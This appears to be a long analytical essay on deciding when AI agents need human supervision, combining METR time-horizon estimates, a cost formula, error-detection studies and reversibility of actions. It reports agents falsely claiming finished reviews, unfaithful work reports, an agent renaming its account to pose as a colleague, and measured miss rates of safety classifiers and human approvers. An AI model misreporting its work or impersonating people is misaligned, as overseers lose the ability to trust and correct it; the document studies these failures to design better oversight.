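Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon has to enter a supplier payment, which takes a clerk five minutes. The curve with a slope of 1 predicts a failure rate of 0.5%. But if the agent has to operate the accounting program by looking at the screen, its horizon may be only 10 to 24 minutes, by METR's ratio for such tasks. The predicted failure rate for the same payment is then between 17% and 34%.

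Step 4 can fail even when step 3 is true. *ARC* (2026), a governance design for robots, gives the example of a robot that works unsupervised in a warehouse but should not automatically be allowed to do so in a care home. *ARC* treats the robot as equally capable in both places, which is too generous because a care home presents many situations that never come up in a warehouse. But even an equally capable robot could do far more harm in the care home.

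Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's first study, writes in METR's note on limitations that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean "we can delegate tasks under X hours to ...". Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The agent may need half as many interventions, but it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

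A longer task can itself be a reason for more checking. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses "horizon" for the length of the agent's own run, counted in actions, text or clock time, which is closer to run time than to METR's measure. It treats this length and autonomy as separate dimensions. When both are high, nobody checks the individual steps, later steps build on earlier mistakes, and the system compresses its record of what it did, so the evidence of a mistake can be hidden. METR's success rates already reflect the mistakes that agents catch and correct themselves, so the remaining failures are mostly ones the agent did not notice or could not fix.

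### The case for horizons

Without horizons, a buyer would have to compare agents by their scores on dozens of tests. Cotra calls human working time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, and it is hard to think of a better one. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains that ordinary scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any.

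Measuring capability in hours is a partial solution. Most people have some idea how a ten-minute job differs from a two-day job, but no idea how 62% on a benchmark differs from 71%. Hours don't measure difficulty uniformly either, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed, but they are close enough to compare models whose horizons differ by a factor of ten.

People can also test their expectations against the trend in horizons. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts looked much too conservative. A deployer can use the trend to plan reviews. If horizons double every four months, an agent on sale in December has about eight times the horizon of one tested the previous December, so conclusions about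 what agents cannot do go out of date quickly.

The third advantage is protection against inflated claims. A supplier may boast that its agent worked for 30 hours without stopping, but that is only how long the agent ran, and it could have been failing throughout. METR tests different companies' models with the same procedure and publishes the margins of error. A two-hour horizon is a good reason to doubt a supplier who promises to automate week-long projects.

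In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says he thinks METR's chart has encouraged inflated claims. He wrote in May, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media, and objected that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. That is too strong, since METR also publishes 80% horizons, which come from the same curve. Marcus is right that the 50% success rate behind the headline number is far below what a bank would want. But not every job needs a bank's standard, and a reader's comment below his essay points out that a 50% success rate can be transformative when a person checks each result and keeps only the good ones.

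### A milestone with two parts

OpenAI's definition of a "research intern" includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but only under human direction, so it specifies both task length and supervision. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* traces the goal of building one to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an intern-level research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern-level goal.

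The "few days" resemble a horizon, although OpenAI gives no success rate. "Under human direction" describes how the company uses the system. Its staff still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up and whether to release a system. A reader who forgot that phrase would think OpenAI had let its agents do several days' research alone. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI's description of the 2028 goal also includes human supervision, so the company doesn't treat longer tasks as a reason to remove that supervision.

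The same report shows OpenAI giving a more capable model less freedom. On 7 August, OpenAI required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Astra's share of computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week, and other models took up most of the difference. Skill at breaking into computers makes an agent more useful for some security work and more dangerous when it goes wrong, so evidence of greater ability can be a reason to reduce independence.

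### When supervision can go

A deployer can replace the four-step argument with a comparison of costs. Suppose the agent does a task and a person either checks the work before it takes effect or does not. Six quantities matter:

- p is the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind.
- h is the cost of supervising one task, mostly the supervisor's time. (It is an amount of money here, not a horizon.)
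- dₛ is the detection probability with supervision, the chance that someone or something notices an error before it does its damage.
- d is the detection probability without supervision, when only automatic tests, alarms or later readers might notice.
- c is the cost of redoing a task after a caught error.
- L is the loss from an uncaught error.

The agent fails with probability 1 − p. With supervision, the deployer always pays h, and each failure costs either c or L, depending on whether the supervisor catches it:

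cost with supervision = h + (1 − p) × (dₛ × c + (1 − dₛ) × L)

Without supervision, the deployer saves h but catches fewer errors:

cost without supervision = (1 − p) × (d × c + (1 − d) × L)

Removing supervision is cheaper when the second cost is below the first. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives the condition:

**h > (1 − p) × (dₛ − d) × (L − c)**

The right side is the average amount that supervision saves per task. Supervision helps only when the supervisor catches an error that nothing else would have caught, and each such catch replaces a loss of L with a redo costing c. If the average saving is smaller than h, the supervisor's time costs more than it saves.

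A horizon can help estimate only p. According to METR's note, measuring the time a person spends prompting, waiting and checking requires much more detailed records, such as logs or screen recordings. The same records would help a deployer estimate h. Detection and loss are harder to estimate (see "What evidence shows that errors would be noticed in time?" and "Can a mistake be undone, and how much harm could it do?").

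### A code change and a payment

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks. A supervisor would catch 90% of its errors, while automatic checks alone would catch 60%. Supervising a task costs $25, and redoing one costs $50. These numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the first job, the agent drafts a change to the code of an internal tool, and an uncaught error costs $300 in lost time before somebody fixes it. The right side of the condition is 0.2 × 0.3 × $250, which is $15. Supervision costs more than that, at $25, so the agent can do this job without it.

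In the second job, the agent pays a supplier, and an uncaught error sends $20,000 to the wrong account with no way to recover it. The right side is 0.2 × 0.3 × $19,950, or $1,197, so removing the supervisor to save $25 would be a mistake. With everything else unchanged, the agent's success rate would have to exceed about 99.6% before supervision stopped being worth its cost.

| | Draft code change | Supplier payment |
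|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error | $300 | $20,000 |
| What supervision saves per task | $15 | $1,197 |
| What supervision costs per task | $25 | $25 |
| Expected total cost with supervision | $40 | $434 |
| Expected total cost without supervision | $30 | $1,606 |

The four-step argument would lead to the wrong conclusion about which of these two tasks is safer to delegate. The payment takes a clerk five minutes and the code change might take a programmer most of an hour, so the payment looks safer if length is the only guide.

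The condition only compares two ways of using an agent, and neither may be good enough, so the company should first compare the agent with a person. If a person can do either job correctly for $50, the cost of redoing it, the totals show that the agent saves money on the code change. On the payment, the agent costs more than eight times as much as the person, even with a supervisor, so the company shouldn't use it for payments under either arrangement.

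One can also turn the condition round and ask how large the loss can be before supervision is worth paying for. With the same costs and detection probabilities, the limit depends on the success rate:

| Agent's success rate | Supervision is worth its cost if an uncaught error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $217 |
| 80% | $467 |
| 95% | $1,717 |
| 99% | $8,383 |
| 99.9% | $83,383 |

Marcus's objection to the 50% bar therefore applies strongly to the payment but much less to small internal jobs. The table also shows that, for an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a one-hour task, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler calculated could put the predicted success rate anywhere from about 87% to 97%, and the limit on the loss from about $700 to $3,200. A deployer who uses the horizon as a threshold cannot ignore an error of that size, although a forecaster can.

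### Could a long enough horizon settle it?

The best reply in defense of horizons is that the right side of the condition approaches zero as p approaches 1. A sufficiently able agent would rarely fail at a five-minute payment task, so poor detection and large losses would hardly matter. For any fixed loss, some horizon should be long enough to justify independence.

If the curve has a slope of 1, a 99.6% success rate on a five-minute task requires a horizon of about 20 hours on that kind of work. If horizons for operating a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, the corresponding software horizon is between 800 and 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours would take five and a half to seven doublings, or roughly two years at one doubling every four months.

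This reply deserves more weight than critics of horizons usually give it, because many jobs that need a supervisor today probably won't in a few years. But success rates may not keep rising towards 100% as the curve assumes, because some failures come from the request rather than a lack of skill. An invoice may list an old account number, or a fraudster may have sent it. If one payment in 100 has a fault the agent cannot see, its success rate cannot exceed 99%, however long its horizon. Existing tests could not confirm the 99.6% either, given how many varied tasks METR thinks even a 99% horizon would need. To support the claim at the usual level of confidence, an agent would have to complete more than 700 varied payments without a failure.

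A better agent may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Suppose the payment agent's failure rate halves, from 20% to 10%, but its remaining errors look so plausible that automatic checks catch only 20% of them instead of 60%. Supervision would then save 0.1 × 0.7 × $19,950, or about $1,397, per payment. This is more than before, so the case for supervising the agent would be stronger even though it fails less often. Finding out whether real agents change in this way requires evidence beyond a horizon calculated from passes and failures.

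### Who pays for the mistake

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a closely related decision, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. Their "verification surplus" is the gain from checking minus its cost:

Φ(s) = (1 − pₐ) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here pₐ is the AI's success rate, b is the worker's benefit from success, ℓ is the worker's loss from failure, and p_w is the worker's chance of redoing the task correctly. C_w is the cost of the redo, φ(s) is the share of errors the worker catches with effort s, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The surplus has the same structure as the condition above, except that Huang and colleagues allow for a failed redo and assume that nobody notices errors without effort, which corresponds to d = 0.

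Unlike a single L, their model accounts for the worker bearing the cost of checking while the employer bears most of the loss. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. With these numbers, a worker who can catch two thirds of the errors at full effort and loses 2.5 by redoing a task does best at about 68% of full effort, while the employer would prefer full effort.

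A worker who could catch only 23% of errors at full effort is best off handing every task to the AI and checking nothing. The employer is then worse off than if the worker had never had access to AI. The worker in this example is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. A slight improvement in the AI may also be enough to make a worker switch suddenly from checking to not checking.

This applies to the programmers who turned off Claude Code's permission requests. The programmer deals with the interruptions, but the company bears the loss when a wrong command takes down a live system. Whoever sets the agent's permissions should therefore use the company's loss for L, even if the programmer would be happy with less supervision.

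### What the condition simplifies

L is an average over errors, so it doesn't show whether a few of them are disastrous. If 999 of every 1,000 uncaught errors cost $100 each and one costs $200,000, the average is about $300, the same as for the draft code change. A company that has seen only a few dozen errors would probably estimate L at $100 and not learn otherwise until the expensive error happened. A small company might also refuse the risk at an average of $300, because it could not survive a $200,000 loss.

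The success rate can change during a task, too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup file lacked a login step, even though it had already inspected the file and the step was there. A supervisor who saw the first mistake could take over, check later claims more carefully or let the agent carry on. If early mistakes predict later ones, p should fall as soon as the first appears, while the agent's horizon stays the same. A deployer could then start with light supervision and tighten it only in sessions that go wrong.

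Real decisions rarely include figures for every term, but they can follow the same reasoning. Zheng and colleagues describe a second ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rated it C4 and run it at A3. Its outputs can be compared with the true data and its repairs are reversible, which supports letting it act. But a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person approves the consequential ones. The oil-field advisory system, which they rated C3, runs at A2 because nobody can independently verify its conclusions. The more capable system has more freedom, but Zheng and colleagues justify the difference by whether errors can be detected and reversed, and they allow either system's level of independence to be raised or lowered without rating its capability again.

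### What a horizon is good for

A horizon gives a starting estimate of p, the agent's chance of success, for tasks like those in the test. A coding job that takes an hour for an employee who knows the project may be a 5-hour to 18-hour task on METR's scale. The curve for an agent with a 16-hour horizon gives a success rate of 76% at 5 hours and 47% at 18 hours. The company can stop supervising the draft code change if p is above two thirds, which falls within that range, so the horizon doesn't settle the decision. The company could get a better estimate by having the agent attempt a few dozen past changes and counting how many it does well.

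Trials are even more useful for a recurring job. GPT-5's uneven results suggest that an agent with a given horizon might almost always succeed or almost always fail at a particular monthly report. OpenAI's separate success rates for monitoring training runs and writing inference code are likewise much more informative about those jobs than any average by task length.

A short horizon is a stronger reason to withhold independence than a long one is to grant it. The test tasks have clear instructions and come with everything the agent needs, so an agent that fails them will usually do no better on a vaguer version at work. If an uncaught error costs $1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the agent needs a success rate of about 91%. The 16-hour curve reaches that rate only for tasks of up to an hour and a half on METR's scale, or 5 to 18 minutes for an insider. That is reason enough for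 the company not to hand over half-day jobs of this kind without supervision for now. An agent with special tools for a narrow job may beat its general horizon, but the company should ask for evidence of that first.

A weak agent can run alone when its mistakes cost almost nothing. For example, an agent might suggest labels for a company's picture library and get half of them wrong. Each wrong label wastes about a dollar's worth of somebody's search time, and correcting it by hand would cost two dollars. L is then smaller than c, so the right side of the condition is negative and no supervision is worth paying for. Even with a horizon of two minutes, the agent could run unsupervised, provided that it can only add labels. It would need a supervisor as soon as the company used the labels to decide which pictures to delete.

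## What evidence shows that errors would be noticed in time?

Whether a deployer can remove a supervisor depends partly on the detection probability d, and a horizon gives no estimate of it. Together with the success rate p, it determines the undetected error rate, the share of all tasks that end in an error nobody notices before it does its damage:

u = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, with checks that catch 60% of its errors, leaves undetected errors in 8% of tasks (0.2 × 0.4). A company could halve that rate by using an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks or by improving its checks to catch 80% of errors. It can estimate the agent's success rate by counting successes, but the share of errors caught is harder to estimate because ordinary records contain only the errors that somebody caught.

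The share of an agent's changes that staff reverse doesn't show how many errors they missed. A reversal rate of 6% could mean that 10% of the changes were bad and staff noticed 60% of those, which leaves 4% of all changes bad and undetected. It could also mean that 30% were bad and staff noticed only 20% of those, which leaves 24%.

Telling these cases apart requires planting known errors in the work, running the usual checks and counting the misses. If the checks catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of d is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so between 3% and 30% of errors could be getting through. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Mistakes copied from the agent's own past failures are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to catch.

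### What the agent admits

The agent itself can detect errors with the least extra effort, by stopping when it is unsure or reporting that it has failed. Claude Code's stops for clarification show that agents sometimes recognise uncertainty, but counting those stops misses the times when an agent should have stopped but carried on.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how truthfully agents report unfinished work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job asked the agent to go through a set of files small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers compared the agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

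In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It admitted this in only 19.6% of those incomplete reviews, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.6-luna to 41% for Claude Opus 5. In another 52.8%, it claimed that the review was complete, and in the rest it didn't mention the unopened files. If a deployer relied on the final report to find out about skipped work, d would be about 0.2. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably overstate the problem on easy work.

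The researchers had also planted defects in the files. They checked beforehand that a model could find each defect when it read only the relevant files, and that it reported no problem after they removed the defect. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew it was unfinished.

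Unfounded claims are also common in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the public SWE-chat sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Some of these claims were minor. In a related collection of claims that users had challenged, one agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10, and another described a live service as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was an older one without the fix.

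False reports of success may be a particular problem on easy tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the database in AppWorld, a test built around personal apps. Among agents that signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed completion after little exploration. Agents should fail less often on tasks far below their horizon, but a larger share of those failures may go unreported.

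Some agents end nearly every run by declaring the task complete, so the declaration doesn't show whether they succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those declarations were wrong.

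A deployer can run a small version of these tests by mixing a few impossible jobs into the agent's normal work, such as a report that needs a deleted file. The share of these jobs that the agent says it could not finish is an estimate of its detection rate for that kind of failure.

### Tests, validators and monitors

Automatic checks compare a result or an action with a rule. They take little effort to repeat, but they miss errors the rule doesn't cover. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for the program the plugin connects to, and the plugin hung with the real one. In another case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the finished work to the wrong copy of the project.

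A validator can also check the wrong property. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) replaced an agent's reasoning on repeated database questions with fixed scripts. A guard decided which questions a script could answer, and it wrongly accepted 2.6% of naturally reworded questions and 26% of those near the edge of the script's range. A later check compared each script's sequence of steps with earlier runs, but it missed 11 of 13 wrongly accepted cases. The check records which tools a script uses but not the values passed to them, so it can't detect a call to the right tool with the wrong customer number. The sample is small, and the researchers work for the company developing the method, but they were reporting a weakness in their own design.

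Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that replaces human approval and judges actions before they happen. A fast filter checks each action that could do real harm, and a slower model reconsiders any that the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower model | 0.4% | 17% |

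Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 850 harmless ones. The full system would stop eight dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Anyone who had to check 850 false alarms to find nine real ones would soon stop reading the alerts.

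The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could be even higher, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

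A classifier built to block destructive actions is also not designed to stop a report with the wrong total. Checking the substance of the work often takes another AI model, and the results depend heavily on how people set up that model. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, it caught 60% of them. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when they gave it a procedure based on the typical patterns they had found. The patterns and the test reports came from the same collection of sessions, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. A supplier who says only that a second model reviews the agent's work has not said how many errors that model catches.

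The second model also needs the right evidence. Advani found that AI judges rely on the same confident wording that misleads people. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier reads the session, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

### People who approve and people who review

Many deployers treat human approval as the safest check. Anthropic tested this in a study it published when it made auto mode the default. Its research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

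The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline measures approval fatigue directly, whereas the high approval rates in Claude Code's logs were only indirect evidence of it.

The 13.6% figure is probably too low for a programmer protecting their own company's database, because the testers worked on an artificial project and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and the planted commands were the kind its classifier is designed to stop. The developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

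The same experiment shows how little a second check can add. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. A deployer who multiplies the miss rates of several checks assumes that the checks fail independently, and will usually underestimate the number of undetected errors. It is safer to plant errors at the start of the whole process and count how many get through every check.

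Reviewing finished work gives people more context than a permission request does, but it takes much longer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

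| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and to have approved the extra pull requests without it.

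The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but it counts only errors that somebody noticed. It can stay flat while errors become more common and detection gets worse. He and colleagues read their data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and warn that reversals and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. AI review may also have made up for some of the lost human review. Nobody planted errors, so the data can't show which of these happened.

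Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that in 95% of 2,019 sampled pull requests, the developer who proposed the change also accepted it, and that 90% had no approval from any other account. A developer can still read the agent's code carefully, but is then checking work they requested. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in 332 active projects, people reviewed AI-written changes 3 to 12 percentage points less often than other changes, but the gap was no longer consistent when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. People may work harder when they do review AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review, according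 to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

People can also become complacent and trust a system's output because it has usually been right, a tendency known as automation bias. Weber and Taneja propose recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject something and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve in seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system stops admitting new scripts without review. A quarter without a rejection could also mean that there was nothing to reject, and planting a few errors would show whether reviewers were missing them.

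The published detection rates vary so widely that "we have a check" is almost meaningless without a number:

| Detector | Known errors in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own final reports | 774 file reviews with unopened files | 20% |
| AI model with a plain request | False claims in 409 agent reports | 60% |
| Same model with typical patterns | The same claims | 87% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real dangerous actions | 83% |
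| Claude Code's classifier | 1,053 planted commands | 89% |
| Paid testers | The same planted commands | 14% |

Only rows that use the same errors are directly comparable, and their order could easily change for another type of error. For example, a person who knows a customer may notice at once that an invoice is ten times too large, while a classifier looking for destructive commands would let it through.

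### Noticed, but too late

An error that someone notices only after the damage is done doesn't count towards d, so a deployer needs to know how long it takes to detect an error and how long the error takes to do harm.

Suppose a company plants 20 errors and records when its staff or systems notice each one. They notice 12 within an hour and five more by the next morning, and never find the other three. If such errors do harm within an hour, d is 60%. If they do harm only when the weekly release goes out, d is 85%, even though the checks are the same.

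A company might compare its payments with its invoices every morning and find 95% of the wrong payments. If the bank transfers the money within minutes, this check prevents none of the losses, so d is zero. Holding each payment until after the check would raise d to 95% without improving the agent or the check, but it would delay payments by a day.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, one group of developers got 77.1% of their pull requests accepted within an hour. Acceptance alone does no damage, but at that pace a colleague who reads new changes the next morning will find most of them already in the shared code, where other people and agents may have built on them.

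An agent in a slower business can lose money for weeks before anyone adds up the losses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and did not recognise that employees were exploiting its discounts. The business had lost money by the end of the month, and the accounts revealed the problem only after the losses. A rule comparing each price with the purchase cost would have caught the underpriced cubes before the first sale.

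### When checking needs an expert

Most of the evidence on detection comes from software, where checking is unusually easy. Developers can run thousands of tests overnight, and a program that doesn't start is obviously faulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives this as a reason why agents do well in software, and contrasts software with law, where verifying the work takes a qualified practitioner. Long-term planning is harder still, because there is no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early errors compound.

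A detection rate measured on code is therefore weak evidence about a legal or medical job. Software can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the argument. A program can flag a drug dose above the permitted maximum, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for months, and even then the doctor may not know whether the agent's advice caused it. In finance, software can check that payments match invoices, but a bad loan may look fine for years.

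These differences make both checking and measuring d more expensive. To test contract review, one lawyer must write plausible errors and others must look for them, perhaps for an hour per contract. Twenty planted errors could take more than half a week of a lawyer's time and still leave the wide interval calculated earlier. Experts may also disagree about whether a clause is an error. A company that can't afford this test doesn't know its lawyers' detection rate, and should not assume it matches its programmers'.

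### Does review cancel the gain?

If people have to check everything an agent does, the agent may save little time. This is a serious problem, which He and colleagues' company partly avoided by letting work through without human review. Asking staff to approve everything may also catch very few errors. The testers who had already answered 50 requests caught about one dangerous command in 20.

Risk-based review sends people only the work where a mistake would matter. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same principle to automatic review. It doesn't check file reads, or edits inside the project, which developers can inspect and reverse later. A classifier judges most other actions. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

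Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs a month, and 50 of them involve payments, deletions or messages to customers. At $25 a review, checking every job costs $25,000. Checking the 50 risky jobs and a random 48 of the others (about 5%) costs $2,450.

The random sample is used to estimate how many errors get past the automatic checks. It does little to stop them, since reviewers will never see at least 95% of the mistakes in the low-risk work. If reviewers find six errors in 288 sampled jobs over six months, the undetected error rate is about 2%. If planted errors show that reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the better estimate is 2.6%. By the same arithmetic as for a 99% horizon, about 300 sampled jobs without an error would support a claim that the rate is below 1%, provided the reviewers would have noticed any errors.

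The sample also shows whether the company has sorted its jobs correctly by risk. Weber and Taneja's guard made most of its mistakes near the boundary of what it was supposed to accept, and a rule that separates risky jobs from safe ones is likely to do the same. For example, an agent might update a customer's address, which looks harmless, just before another system posts a replacement bank card to it. Reviewers who checked only payments and deletions would miss that job, but a random sample would eventually include one like it.

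## Can a mistake be undone, and how much harm could it do?

Reviewers who check a sample of address changes may find the error a week after the bank posted the card. The bank can cancel the card within minutes and send another, but a stranger knows the customer's name and where she banks. The loss L in the condition for removing supervision therefore depends on how much harm an error does and how much of that harm is still reversible.

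### Three classes of action

An action is undoable if someone can put everything back as it was. A programmer can undo an agent's edit to a file under version control, because the software keeps every earlier version. An action is compensable if nobody can take it back but a further action can make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge. An action is final if neither is possible, for example when a customer has read a message or an outsider has received private data. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate programs through the screen, uses nearly the same classes. It warns against interfaces that mislead people into thinking they can undo everything.

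Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) restates this definition in its work on preventing risky tool calls. A deployer should apply the definition to everything the action affected, including what people have learned. An agent that publishes a salary list and removes it ten minutes later has restored the website, but some employees may have read the list.

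*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always return an agent to an earlier point by cutting off the later part of the text the agent is working from, but can only partly undo changes to the outside world.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on where and when it happens. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's change to a version-controlled project as reversible, but not a command that an agent sends to a chemical plant. An email can be undone during the thirty seconds that the mail program holds it, but not once someone has read it. A programmer can easily reverse a code change on the same day, but three weeks later other work may depend on it. A deployer should therefore classify each action by how reversible it will be when somebody is likely to notice an error.

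### Going back to a saved copy

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system. The software makes one before the agent starts, or at intervals. When something goes wrong, staff stop the agent, load the last copy from before the error and start again. They lose whatever the system recorded after that copy, which may include customer orders.

A snapshot restores only what it contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded test in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back, because the company's chat system stored the name.

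A restored agent may also repeat an action that already took effect, such as a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same reference to a repeated request, so the bank ignores the duplicate. An agent's model writes the request from scratch and may word it differently, so the bank may treat it as new.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have started with the same fault. Nobody re-ran the jobs to check these judgements. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to prevent repeated mistakes by restoring the agent and its environment together while keeping a memory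 of the failed attempt.

### Holding an action back

Staging postpones an action's effect so that mistakes can be caught before they need to be undone. The agent works on a copy of the system, and the software puts the agent's outgoing messages and payments in a queue. The whole queue is then checked, and only approved items go out. This fails if something changes between the check and the release, for instance if staff test one version of a program and release the next. It also doesn't suit jobs in which the agent needs a real reply before it can continue, such as booking a hotel to match a confirmed flight.

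Delayed execution is simpler. The system accepts a request, marks it as pending and carries it out after a fixed time unless someone cancels it. For a deletion, it can hide the data at once and erase them later.

The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice a mistake. In the earlier example of 20 planted errors, an overnight delay would let staff cancel 17, compared with 12 for a one-hour delay. But a 48-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. Delays also hold up correct actions, which matters more for payments than for deletions.

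### Making up for an action

Since the 1980s, database engineers have used a method called the saga to compensate for the completed steps of a job that fails partway. They divide a long job into steps and give each step a counter-action. If a later step fails, the software runs the counter-actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If a travel booking failed after reserving a seat, charging a card and sending a confirmation, the software would send a cancellation, refund the card and release the seat.

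*POLAR* describes two systems that adapt this idea to agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the counter-actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions that a separate "undo agent" can reverse. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before giving approval.

Wang and colleagues note that a counter-action can fail. The customer's card may have expired, or the airline may charge for releasing the seat. Even a successful refund doesn't undo the harm to a customer who missed a rent payment because the money was gone for three days.

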